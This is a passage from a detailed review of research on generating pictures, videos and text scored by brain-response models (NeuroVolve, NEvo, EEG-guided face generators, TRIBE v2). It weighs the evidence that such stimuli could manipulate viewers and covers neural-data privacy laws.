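They averaged the models of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and used the result to score 72,000 photographs by predicted amygdala response. They chose the 65 with the highest scores, the 65 with the lowest and the 65 closest to zero. From each photograph in the last group, they generated two pictures, one meant to raise the response and one meant to lower it. This made five sets of 65, or 325 pictures in all.

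The search ran for 500 steps. Chen and colleagues used the pictures from the earliest point at which the second encoding model predicted 95% of the largest change, because later pictures tended to look alike. The pictures meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths with visible teeth, while those meant to lower it mostly showed buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures, with no people.

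Six new participants saw every picture twice in a scanner.

| Comparison of amygdala responses | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring photographs against neutral ones | Higher | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Generated to raise, against neutral photographs | Higher | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Generated to raise, against highest-scoring photographs | No significant difference | 0.870 |
| Lowest-scoring photographs against neutral ones | Lower | 0.002 |
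| Generated to lower, against neutral photographs | No significant difference | 0.088 |
| Generated to lower, against lowest-scoring photographs | No significant difference | 0.741 |

The reported test statistic (F = 38.67, with 4 and 320 degrees of freedom) implies that the five conditions account for about a third of the variation among the pictures' average responses. That is a substantial effect for a region whose fMRI responses are so noisy. The effect would be smaller for one person seeing a picture once, because Chen and colleagues averaged over six people and two viewings before comparing the pictures. Their test also provides more evidence about whether the result would hold for other pictures than about whether it would hold for other people.

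### Was any of it supernormal?

NeuroVolve's pictures produced about as much amygdala activity as the best photographs. They would have had to produce more to count as a supernormal stimulus like the gull chicks' red rod. Someone who wanted to excite a viewer's amygdala could have done as well by searching a large photo library.

Perhaps no picture does much better than a photograph of an expressive face, but there are other explanations. The encoding models learned only from photographs, so their predictions are less reliable for less natural pictures. Chen and colleagues also held back the most extreme pictures, and they think models fitted to individual participants might work better. With six people, the experiment could have missed a small advantage.

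The same group had already found that, in visual areas, synthetic pictures sometimes matched, sometimes beat and sometimes fell short of photographs. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) showed six people photographs and synthetic pictures chosen to excite a face area, a body area or a word area. In the face and body areas, responses to the best synthetic pictures and the best photographs did not differ significantly. In the word area, the photographs produced a stronger response, perhaps because the generator could not produce readable text. It made bottles and watches with illegible markings, while the photographs included road signs.

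The synthetic pictures did produce stronger responses than the natural ones in two areas that the search had not targeted. One was a face area near the front of the temporal lobe, where the advantage appeared again in a second experiment. This is some evidence for a supernormal response in humans, but Gu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic faces may have been novel and required more attention. The stronger response could therefore reflect the difficulty of processing an odd face rather than any attraction to it.

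Gu and colleagues also found that the difference in brain response between "maximal" and "average" pictures was larger where the encoding model was more accurate, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. Better models could therefore produce stronger effects, although it is unclear how much further a brain region's response can be increased.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, ran another fMRI test. They started from random noise and changed the image over 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response of one of five visual regions. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions, though the difference was significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other. The researchers then made images from the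 averaged predictions for four people and showed them to four different people. The selective effect carried over to these new viewers and was significant in three regions. The images were compared with other synthetic images, so the test can't show whether any of them would have produced a stronger response than a good photograph.

### Pictures made for one person

Personalised pictures would matter more for manipulation if they worked much better than pictures made for everyone. For each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and each of six visual regions, Chen and colleagues made 1,000 pictures and kept the 50 with the highest predicted response. Everyone's search started from the same 1,000 photographs, yet the results differed between people. For the face area, two people's pictures emphasised young children, another's showed adult faces with bright graphics and text-like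 elements, and another's showed groups of adults interacting.

In all six regions, the generated pictures for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the pictures for other people. Among the top photographs, this difference was significant in only two regions. Some of these individual differences seem real, since people whose top photographs for the face area were alike also tended to get similar generated pictures (r = 0.80), although this link was weaker or absent in several other regions. Only models scored the personalised pictures, and the eight people never saw them.

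Gu and colleagues fitted a model to each of six participants, using about 2% as much data as the Natural Scenes Dataset has per person, then showed them personalised pictures in a second scan. In the face area that the pictures targeted, personalised synthetic pictures did not produce significantly stronger responses than group pictures or those made for other participants. In three later face areas, they produced stronger responses than pictures made for other participants, and in one of these the responses were also clearly stronger than those to group pictures. Choosing photographs individually brought no reliable benefit.

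Personalisation can change brain responses, but the gains so far have been modest and mostly outside the intended target. They also required hours of scanning for each person.

### From pictures to video

Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, extended the method to two-second videos. The objective is

p* = arg max S_r(G(p))

where p is a text prompt, G is the generator, and S_r is the mean predicted response of region r. Each prompt combines options from a menu of attributes such as subject, lighting, camera movement and type of interaction. The program treats these options like genes. It keeps the best 30% of a population of 20 prompts, recombines them, changes some options at random and repeats. To save time, it first finds a strong still image in 400 trials and then spends 200 trials on how the image should move.

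The videos matched what researchers already know about several regions. For example, videos made for the face area showed faces, and those made for an area that responds to motion showed coherent movement. Movement raised the predicted response above that for the first frame alone, by 0.61 arbitrary units in the motion area and 0.14 in the face area.

In one example, Tang and colleagues started with a frame showing two stacked discs of plasticine. When they optimised the movement for a region that responds to social interaction, the discs acquired face-like features and began to interact. The discs mostly slid and oscillated when the movement was optimised for the motion area instead.

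The encoding model predicted that NEvo's videos would activate these regions at least as strongly as both real videos that draw strong responses and the clips researchers normally use to locate the regions. But nobody has yet shown the videos to people in a scanner, which Tang and colleagues say is necessary. NeuroVolve also gives reason for caution. Its second encoding model usually predicted that generated pictures would produce stronger responses in visual regions than the best photographs, but when people saw generated pictures in the amygdala experiment, the responses only equalled those to the best photographs.

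Other encoding models cover more than vision. TRIBE v2, for instance, predicts average fMRI responses to video, sound and language (*Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, 2026).

### From brain activity to feelings and actions

We cannot tell what someone feels from increased activity in their amygdala. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2025) built encoding models from brain recordings of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. They then gave the models two standard collections of emotional pictures that other people had rated. The predicted amygdala response rose with pleasantness among the pleasant pictures and with unpleasantness among the unpleasant ones. It did not track ratings of arousal (p = 0.740). A generator that maximised this prediction could therefore produce either very pleasant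 or very unpleasant pictures.

These responses were predicted by weak models. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was only about 0.05 in the amygdala, compared with 0.22 in early visual areas. Jang and Kragel also note that the film may not have provoked strong and varied emotions such as acute fear. Still, the finding doesn't support treating amygdala activity as a measure of pleasure, or even of excitement.

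NeuroVolve may have produced smiling faces partly because its encoding models were trained on photographs of everyday scenes. Training on more frightening pictures might have produced snakes or injuries. The six participants had to watch a central dot and press a button when a picture repeated, but they did not rate their feelings. Some may have found the faces pleasant, and the slightly unnatural teeth may have unsettled others.

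The pictures generated to raise amygdala activity produced more activity than the top photographs in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Researchers often associate this area with reward, so the result could mean that the generated pictures were more desirable. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the brain may have worked harder to recognise somewhat unnatural pictures.

The scratch-card experiment on near misses showed that a strong feeling need not lead to action. To test whether optimised pictures manipulate people, researchers would have to give viewers something to decide, such as whether to keep watching or what to buy, and compare the generated pictures with the best ordinary ones. They would also need to ask viewers afterwards whether they endorsed their choices. The picture and sentence experiments measured brain responses instead, so we can't tell from them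 whether anyone was manipulated.

### What the researchers hope to achieve

The purpose of this research was to learn what brain regions respond to, not to run such tests. For decades, neuroscientists have studied the visual system by guessing what a region might respond to and making pictures to check. That approach found areas for faces, places and words, but it can miss anything nobody thinks to try. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. An automated search can look for the common feature without anyone guessing it first.

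Researchers also hope for medical uses. Tuckute and colleagues suggest sentences that strongly activate the language network could help surgeons locate it quickly before or during an operation. Gu and colleagues hope pictures might eventually alter activity in specific brain networks without surgery, and more precisely than existing methods such as magnetic stimulation through the skull. Bashivan says in Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019) that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion might help treat disorders such as depression.

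None of these experiments treated patients. Chen and colleagues showed each picture for two seconds. A treatment would need to change how people feel for much longer than that, and so would most attempts to manipulate viewers. The Natural Scenes Dataset and the NeuroVolve code are public, so a company could repeat the search without owning a scanner, but it would still have to test whether the resulting pictures led to more sales than its existing photographs.

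## Generators that read the viewer's brain or body signals in real time

NeuroVolve and similar projects choose pictures using encoding models built from earlier recordings. A generator can also respond to live signals from the person watching. Most such systems built so far use EEG, which is fast and much cheaper than fMRI. But few of them have run in a live loop with real people, and the best-known experiment did not.

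### Faces that match what a person is looking for

*Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020) tested whether EEG could guide a face generator. The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs. It makes each face from a list of 512 numbers, called a latent vector, and similar lists give similar faces. The researchers generated 70,000 faces at random. An assessor discarded the flawed ones and sorted the rest, leaving 1,961 faces in eight categories: male, female, young, old, blond, dark-haired, smiling and not smiling.

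Thirty volunteers at the University of Helsinki completed a task for each category while wearing a 32-electrode cap. In the blond task, for example, faces appeared at a rate of two per second, and the volunteers concentrated on the blond ones without pressing anything. Twenty of every 70 faces matched the category.

Faces that matched the task produced a larger P300, a wave in the EEG that grows when someone notices something rare or relevant to a task. The difference peaked 464 milliseconds after the face appeared and averaged 2.36 microvolts. The researchers trained a classifier for each person and task to recognise this difference. The classifier for the blond task learned from the same person's responses in other tasks, such as looking for smiling or old faces, but never from the blond or dark-haired tasks. It therefore had to detect that the person had found a target, regardless of which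 feature they were looking for.

The latent vector of the new face was

ẑ = Σ yᵢzᵢ / Σ yᵢ

where zᵢ is the latent vector of face i, and yᵢ is 1 if the classifier was more than 70% confident of a match and 0 otherwise. In other words, the program averaged the faces that the classifier had picked out, of which there were between 5 and 60.

Averaging makes the method tolerant of mistakes. Given one matching and one non-matching face, the classifier ranked the matching one higher only about 79% of the time. But if 70% of the faces it picks out in the blond task are blond, their average should lie about 70% of the way from a typical dark-haired face to a typical blond one. The average of a random selection would lie only 29% of the way. Irrelevant features, such as a wide chin, mostly cancel out.

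The volunteers came back one to three months later to judge the results. The researchers mixed the EEG-guided faces with controls, made either by shuffling the classifier's decisions or by averaging the faces it had classed as non-matching. Neither the volunteers nor the laboratory assistant knew which faces were which.

| How the program made the face | Chosen as matching the category | Mean rating for the feature (1 to 5) |
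|---|---|---|
| From faces classed as matching | 90% | 4.61 |
| From shuffled decisions | 42.3% | 2.95 |
| From faces classed as non-matching | 2.5% | 1.09 |

The volunteers accepted 77% of the faces without a smile, the method's worst result. Celebrities smile a lot in photographs, so the GAN may have been biased towards smiling.

This is a strong result with good controls, but the generator did not respond to anyone live. GANs needed too much computing power to run live, so Kangassalo and colleagues recorded all the EEG first and then fed it to the program in the original order. Spapé told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that a closed control loop is "not exactly what we are doing". The volunteers were also cooperating and had a clear goal, which the program recovered. That is much easier than discovering what someone wants when they aren't trying to communicate it.

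### Faces that a person finds attractive

Michiel Spapé and colleagues (2021) then used personal taste instead of an assigned category. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers viewed generated portraits one at a time and concentrated on those they found attractive. The researchers used each volunteer's EEG to generate new portraits for them. In a double-blind test against matched controls, the new portraits fitted the volunteers' preferences with over 80% accuracy.

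People agree much less about who is attractive than about who is blond, so this experiment comes closer to personalised persuasion. But the accuracy concerns only which faces people liked, not anything they did as a result.

It is also unclear what the EEG added. The NESS (2021), a sceptics' website, pointed out that the procedure would have worked if the volunteers had swiped left or right instead. A later experiment with 30 people supports this. Davis (2022), in *Brain Supervised Image Editing*, used EEG responses to teach a program to make a face look older or add a smile, and found that it edited faces about as well as a program taught with manual labels. The Helsinki researchers hope that brain signals might eventually reveal attitudes people are unaware of, such as implicit bias. But they checked the attractive faces against people's stated opinions, which can't show that EEG can detect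 attitudes people are unaware of.

EEG does have the advantage that the viewer doesn't have to do anything. HIIT's *Computers can predict our preferences directly from our brain* (2021) describes how the same researchers also tried to predict a person's reactions to faces the person had not yet seen. They matched that person's pattern of brain responses with other people's, much as a shopping site recommends what similar customers bought. If this worked well, a system would need fewer recordings from each new viewer.

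### MindPilot

MindPilot is a more recent attempt to find images that bring a person's EEG closer to a chosen target. Li and colleagues tested it in three ways, only one of which used live brain signals to choose the images.

The first tests used simulated EEG, which a neural network predicted from each image. The similarity between the predicted and target signals averaged 0.60 for random images, 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. The last figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because picking the best step would raise the score even if the search were random.

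In the second test, ten people memorised a target picture and then viewed a series of other images, with their EEG determining which images came next. They also rated how closely each image resembled the target. These ratings rose over ten steps, although the program did not use them. The EEG-based scores also correlated with the ratings, but Li and colleagues excluded four of the ten people from that analysis because of poor recordings, and the study records contain no numerical threshold for exclusion. With so few people, excluding four could have changed the correlation substantially.

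The third test, which did not use EEG, aimed to improve people's mood. Participants rated how each image made them feel, from 0 for sad or unpleasant to 1 for happy or pleasant, and the program used the ratings to choose the next images. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. This shows that a generator can find images that people rate as more pleasant when people keep giving it feedback. However, the participants knew the goals of the study, which may have raised their ratings.

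### EmotivChat

*Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*, Wei's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a live loop with a consumer headset. The system, EmotivChat, helps people design a chair or a lamp by generating one image after another. Each image filled the screen for five seconds while a 14-electrode Emotiv headset recorded the user's EEG. The manufacturer's software turned the recording into scores for "excitement" and "interest" twice a second.

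EmotivChat always explored new designs in the first two rounds. After that, it edited the existing prompt if excitement had risen by 10% since the previous image. Otherwise, it wrote a new prompt and generated a new design. A very high or very low interest score overrode the excitement score.

Wei recruited 38 people and had usable image-task recordings from 31. Each person tried the EEG version and a control version that ignored the EEG. They rated the images 0.50 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 with the EEG version (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.91). But measured excitement, which was supposed to explain the greater satisfaction, did not differ significantly between the versions.

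Another possible explanation is that the control version always applied the same routine to the prompt, while the EEG version could switch between editing a design and starting again. In interviews, people praised the EEG version for continuity and for remembering their earlier requests, as one would expect if it sometimes kept the existing design. A program that switched at random might have pleased them just as much. Wei could have tested this by giving some users a sham version driven by another person's EEG.

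Another 29 recordings came from a task in which people brainstormed about working from home. EmotivChat used a "stress" score to choose between sympathy, a mild challenge and ordinary encouragement. This did not make people's stress levels significantly steadier (p = 0.321). Many participants found the EEG version more inspiring, but some found its interruptions abrupt or confusing.

Wei hid the scores from users because people who saw them in pilot tests began to describe their own feelings differently. A product could exploit this effect even with a useless sensor, by telling people they were excited.

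### Proposals and demonstrations without participants

ReTiNA-Cinema, the system that redraws old films, is fast enough to respond live. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues estimate that a change in the EEG begins to affect the picture within 100 to 150 milliseconds. However, their demonstrations used prerecorded EEG, so no viewer was influencing the film. They propose controlled experiments with real and sham EEG.

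Their software can also combine signals from two viewers. The complexity of each person's EEG helps select one of four visual styles, and the synchrony between their brains sets how strongly the style alters the film. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues caution that two people may show synchronised brain activity only because they are watching the same film.

*Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (Kasahara, Oka and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment that would test manipulation much more directly. A participant would first rate how strongly various pictures evoke a mental state, such as fear, and a decoder would learn to recognise that state from fMRI. A generator would then make pictures intended to strengthen that state. The participant would try to change their brain activity so the decoder could no longer detect it, and the generator would adapt in response. The aim is to learn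 how well people can resist such a system.

The paper is an opinion piece with no participants or results. But the group has experience with a related technique called decoded neurofeedback, in which people receive a reward when their brain activity happens to resemble a chosen pattern. Kasahara and colleagues report that earlier such experiments reduced fear responses and changed people's preferences for faces without their intent or awareness. These effects are closer to covert influence than anything in the EEG experiments, but they came from repeated rewards in a scanner, and nobody has shown that generated pictures could produce them.

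### Comparing AI-made and human-made music

Even without sensor feedback, a generator might also affect the body more than human work does. *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Nikolaj Fišer, Miguel Ángel Martín-Pascual and Celia Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) reports on 88 people who watched videos with different soundtracks. Their pupils widened more with AI-generated music. They also described it as more arousing, and the human-composed music as more familiar.

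Nobody had trained the music generator to widen pupils, so the effect was not the result of optimisation. The wider pupils may reflect excitement or the effort of making sense of unfamiliar music. We would need to compare many more pieces and composers before concluding that AI music in general is more arousing.

### Noise, delay and consumer devices

Live systems have to work with whatever one person's body provides in a few seconds. Wei gives typical delays for several signals.

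| Signal | Typical delay | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.1 to 1 second | Movement, muscle activity |
| Pupil and eye movements | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | Lighting, shifts of gaze |
| Face and voice | 0.3 to 1 second | Hidden feelings, context |
| Skin conductance | 1 to 5 seconds | Temperature, movement |
| Heart-rate variability | 10 seconds to 1 minute | Breathing, posture |

These delays limit how many outputs a system can try on one viewer. If each clip needs ten seconds for a skin response to rise and fade, testing 10,000 clips would take about 28 hours. At the Helsinki rate of two faces a second, testing 10,000 faces would take 83 minutes. A large platform could avoid this limit by testing different clips on different people, but it would then learn what works on average rather than on one person.

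A system can reduce noise by showing each image several times and averaging the responses, but this takes longer. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between viewings, averaging the responses to four viewings of each face would raise the Helsinki classifier's ranking accuracy from 79% to about 95%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because people react less to a face they have just seen.

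Calibration also takes time. Each volunteer's session in Helsinki lasted about an hour, including set-up. Kangassalo and colleagues discarded about 11% of the recordings because of blinks and similar disturbances, even though the volunteers were sitting still in a laboratory. Recordings from someone watching videos on a bus would be far noisier.

Consumers can buy EEG headsets from companies such as Emotiv and Muse, and wristbands that measure skin conductance and pulse. The Emotiv headset Wei used has felt pads that the wearer must soak in salt water. Emotiv says its excitement score is about 80% accurate, but it keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't easily check what the score measures. Mass-market products seem more likely to get emotional signals from cameras and microphones, because phones already have them.

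A developer can also do without a sensor, as in EmoReward. In *EmoFeedback2*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with scores from another AI model, which estimated how pleasant and arousing each image was. When people rated the results, the images missed the requested level of arousal by 0.72 points on average, a modest improvement over 0.90 for the best rival generator.

### Biofeedback and therapy

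Some people want a machine to react to their bodies. *Personalized Animations for Affective Feedback* (Scheirer, Picard and Cantrell, 2025) describes a biofeedback system, which shows people their own bodily signals so that they can learn to notice or control them. The user describes a meaningful object or scene to a language model, which writes the code for an animation. The animation then changes with the user's skin conductance, measured by a wrist sensor.

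Scheirer and colleagues designed the system with autistic adults, many of whom have difficulty sensing changes in their own bodies. They report case studies with 12 people, whose responses varied considerably. Case studies can't establish how much the animations helped, but the design avoids much of the worry about manipulation because the user chooses what appears and can see how the signal changes, and the system isn't designed to raise arousal.

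Therapy is a harder case because it sometimes requires distress. Kasahara and colleagues suggest that their fMRI system might help treat post-traumatic stress disorder by exposing people repeatedly to frightening pictures until their fear subsides. They acknowledge that a generator set to maximise fear could seriously upset a patient. As a safeguard, they suggest rewarding brain patterns linked to the feared thing without showing it. This would be less distressing, but the patient would be less aware of what was happening, so it would need especially careful consent.

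### Rules on neural data

Lawmakers have started to regulate brain recordings, mainly to protect privacy. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It calls for the protection of mental privacy and advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems. It seems to include skin conductance, because peripheral nerves control the sweat glands. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so data from a headset that only estimated boredom might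 not be covered.

California also excludes information inferred from non-neural data. These state laws would probably not stop a company from using an encoding model to predict how viewers' brains would respond to a video, because the company would not be measuring those viewers. The EU's AI Act, whose preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces, prohibits certain manipulative techniques whether or not they use neural data.

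## TRIBE v2 and the attempt to predict engagement from simulated brain activity

A company can download a model that predicts viewers' brain responses without measuring them. Meta released the model, TRIBE v2, in March 2026, and within days a developer was using it to score headlines. Others have built tools on it for rating videos and adverts. In July, two researchers tested whether the model's predictions match the parts of YouTube videos that people replay, and found no evidence that they do.

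### How TRIBE v2 works

TRIBE v2 takes a video, its sound and a transcript of its speech, or whichever of these is available. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes how three existing AI models turn this material into lists of numbers twice a second. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the numbers over a window of 100 seconds. It then predicts an fMRI value for each second at 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Training reduced the squared difference between these predictions and real recordings.

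Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) mentions a dataset of more than 700 volunteers, but d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on data from only 25 of them. These 25 people provided 451.6 hours of fMRI while watching films, short clips and episodes of *Friends* or listening to spoken stories. The researchers tested the model on another 666.1 hours from 695 other people.

TRIBE v2 predicts the average viewer's brain response better than any particular viewer's. In the cleanest test data, recordings of 176 people watching film clips, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, about twice as strongly as a typical participant's own recording did. Scores for individuals are lower, and the first version of TRIBE won a 2025 competition against 262 other teams with an average correlation of 0.21. Accuracy kept rising as d'Ascoli and colleagues added training data,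 so later models will probably do better.

TRIBE v2 also reproduces some textbook findings, such as the areas that respond to faces, places and written words. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found that it places the response to movement correctly. Of the 1% of points most sensitive to movement, 22% fell in the brain's motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. But the model showed no sign of the usual difference between responses to things on the left and right of the screen, and no map of pitch in the hearing areas. The left-right difference is probably missing because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole frame, which discards position.

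### Cheap predictions and the tools built on them

Watching 10,000 one-minute clips in a scanner would take one person about 167 hours, and researchers would need several people to average out the noise. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reports that predicting the brain response to each clip took 6 to 13 minutes of processor time. At that rate, 100 rented processors could score 10,000 clips in 10 to 22 hours.

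Meta's licence allows only non-commercial use of TRIBE v2, but a large company could still train its own version. D'Ascoli and colleagues needed a day on 128 processors to extract the features and another day on one processor to train the model. The company would also need permission to use the brain recordings, or recordings of its own.

Four days after the release, *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool* (Yesilyurt, 2026) introduced NeuralSEO, a program meant to help web pages attract more clicks from search engines. The user enters a keyword, and a language model writes 10 to 20 possible titles. A speech program reads each title aloud, and TRIBE v2 predicts the brain's response. NeuralSEO then ranks the titles by predicted activity in regions linked to attention and presents the ranking as a forecast of clicks. It also scores opening paragraphs from 0 to 100 on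 qualities such as "hook strength". Yesilyurt describes the tool as experimental and reports no comparison with actual clicks.

Other tools have similar aims. *TRIBE2* offers to predict where a video "loses the viewer", and *Ad Brain Scorer* compares adverts side by side. NeuralPrint lets users choose an objective, including "Persuasion", "Retention" and "Calm & Wellbeing". Its sample advice is to move a cliff scene into a video's first three seconds to get an earlier amygdala response. NeuroPeer's *Technical Manifesto* urges creators to "iterate on the neural response, not the engagement metrics".

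These scores rely heavily on reverse inference from brain activity to feelings. Some are also supposed to reflect regions that the cortical predictions don't cover. NeuroPeer advertises a "Hook Score" based partly on the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the striatum that researchers associate with anticipating rewards. But it advertises predictions for 20,484 points on the cortex, and the accumbens lies deep beneath the cortex. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) recommends generally treating comparisons between TRIBE v2 and real scans as qualitative, which makes a score of 78 out of 100 look far too precise.

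### An image that excites the simulated face area

Someone could also use TRIBE v2 to create material. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a single consumer graphics card to adjust a still image over 3,000 steps, raising the model's predicted response in one region relative to the rest of the cortex. They did not use an image generator, because one trained on photographs might produce faces as a result of its training, regardless of TRIBE v2's predictions.

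For the face area, all five attempts produced recognisable fragments of faces, such as eyes, noses and jaws.

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image scored about four times as high as the photograph. This resembles a supernormal stimulus, but Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph and showed none of the images to people. They suspect the search partly exploited quirks of the model. When they allowed colour, the search added a fine pink and teal texture that raised the score without making the face clearer. NeuroVolve's human test suggests that the advantage may also disappear in real brains.

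### The YouTube replay test

Sahu and Pandey tested TRIBE v2 against viewers' behaviour. YouTube shows which parts of a popular video people replay most, using 100 markers spread over its length. The researchers took 48 videos in 11 categories, including music, comedy and science, and compared the replay data for the first 60 seconds of each with the model's predictions.

They describe their model as the winner of the 2025 competition. The first version of TRIBE won that competition, but they ran the second. They name the released TRIBE v2 files, and their output has 20,484 points, whereas the first version predicted activity in only 1,000 larger areas.

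To get one number per second, they calculated

e_t = √((1/V) Σ P²_{t,v})

where P_{t,v} is the predicted response at point v in second t, and V is the number of points. Squaring makes falls in activity count as much as rises, so e_t measures how strongly a moment affects the cortex as a whole.

Both this curve and the replay curve tend to change during a video, partly because people often replay openings. Two curves that start high and then fall will correlate even if the model's predictions don't distinguish exciting moments from dull ones. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a smooth trend (a + bt + ct²) to each curve, subtracted it, and correlated what was left.

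The average correlation was +0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Loudness alone, which needs no brain model, reached +0.040, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.74). Looking at particular networks or regions of the cortex did not improve the result. A perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9, so the replay data were not too noisy for the test.

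A more flexible method at first seemed to work much better. Sahu and Pandey trained a program to predict replays from the full pattern of simulated brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen. They then ran several checks on this result.

| Prediction | Correlation with replays |
|---|---|
| From predicted brain activity | 0.47 |
| Average replay curve of the other videos, with no brain data | 0.47 |
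| From predicted brain activity, compared with the wrong videos | 0.32 |
| From predicted brain activity, after removing a more flexible trend | 0.14 |
| The same, compared with the wrong videos | 0.15 |

The program had learned the typical shape of a replay curve. Once the researchers properly removed that shape, its prediction for a video matched the curves of other videos as well as it matched that video's own. Anyone who validates a scoring tool on replay data without these checks could easily report an impressive but meaningless result.

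The study rules out correlations above about 0.14 but not a small effect, and even a weak score can be useful to someone who tests enough clips. If a score correlated at 0.14 with the appeal of whole clips, the highest-scoring of 10,000 clips would be near the 70th percentile of appeal. At a correlation of 0.058, it would be near the 59th. These figures only illustrate the scale, because Sahu and Pandey measured moments within videos.

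Their test has other limits. The model's output left out the accumbens and other deep reward regions. The videos all had between 80,000 and 9 billion views, because YouTube shows replay data only for popular ones. The researchers found no significant link between predicted activity and total views, but a sample without unpopular videos is poorly suited to that question. They also looked only at the first minute. Replays are an imperfect measure of interest, since people also go back to catch something they missed.

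### Forecasts from measured brain activity

Real brain recordings have done better at predicting engagement. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) analysed fMRI data from 36 people who watched 32 YouTube videos from the Discovery and Animal Planet channels. Participants could skip each video after the first four seconds.

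Videos that produced more accumbens activity in those first seconds had more views per day on YouTube (r = 0.46). Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with weighing up value, showed no such link. A statistical model based on four brain regions explained 28% of the variation in daily views, while the participants' choices and ratings explained almost none. The participants' viewing times explained 35% of the variation in the share of a video that YouTube users watched, compared with 16% for their brain activity. Brain activity, viewing times and ratings together explained 51%.

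The correlation of 0.46 is imprecise because it comes from only 32 videos, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.70. YouTube had also recorded the views before the scans, so the result was not a forecast, although few participants recognised any of the videos.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) did forecast future events. Thirty people in a brain scanner decided whether to fund 36 documentary projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Weeks later, 18 of them had reached their funding targets. The group's accumbens activity forecast which would succeed, but its funding decisions did not. The researchers found the same pattern with 32 new people and another set of projects.

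Researchers have also used activity in the accumbens and the surrounding part of the striatum to forecast song popularity, microloans and the sharing of news articles, according to *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*. Most of this work compares whole items, such as songs or videos. Sahu and Pandey mainly compared moments within a video, so their result doesn't directly contradict it.

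The closest comparison is *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception*, an EEG study in which 20 people watched the same ten videos. The researchers used the similarity of the viewers' brain responses at each moment to predict how engaging that moment was. The idea is that people's responses are similar while they pay attention and become less similar when their minds wander.

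### Why a simulated brain may lose the signal

Sahu and Pandey blame averaging, because a model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average response to similar material. If a scene raised activity in half the viewers and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the model's best prediction would be no change. The released version of TRIBE v2 also simulates only one average viewer, so nobody can use it to measure how similar viewers' responses are.

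To get around this, Sahu and Pandey built separate encoding models for four people and calculated how similar the four predicted responses were at each moment. This similarity did not predict replays either (r = −0.04). Simulating individuals did not solve the problem, though the group was small and the models were not very accurate.

Averaging across people might even be expected to help. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, write the value of option o to person i as

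U_io = V_ao + V_io

where V_ao is the part that people share and V_io is particular to the individual. Averaging over many people cancels most of the individual part and keeps the shared part, which is what a forecast of a crowd needs. In their data, accumbens activity was more alike across people than activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. It also forecast the choices of internet users who differed demographically from the people in the scanner. Researchers in this field routinely average over their participants. The missing accumbens therefore seems at least as good an explanation for the failure as averaging across people.

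Averaging across videos may matter more. Sahu and Pandey also tried predicting replays from the visual features that TRIBE v2 uses as input. These predictions correlated at 0.12 with the right video's replays and 0.05 with other videos' replays. The difference is small and of borderline significance (p = 0.06), but it disappeared when they used predicted brain activity instead. Converting visual features into predicted brain activity may have removed what little was distinctive about each video.

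This reflects a basic limit of simulated brains. A real viewer may laugh at a joke that the input features miss, and a scanner can pick up the reaction. TRIBE v2 calculates its response entirely from those features, so its output can't contain any information about a video that the features lack. At best, it can arrange the information they do contain more usefully.

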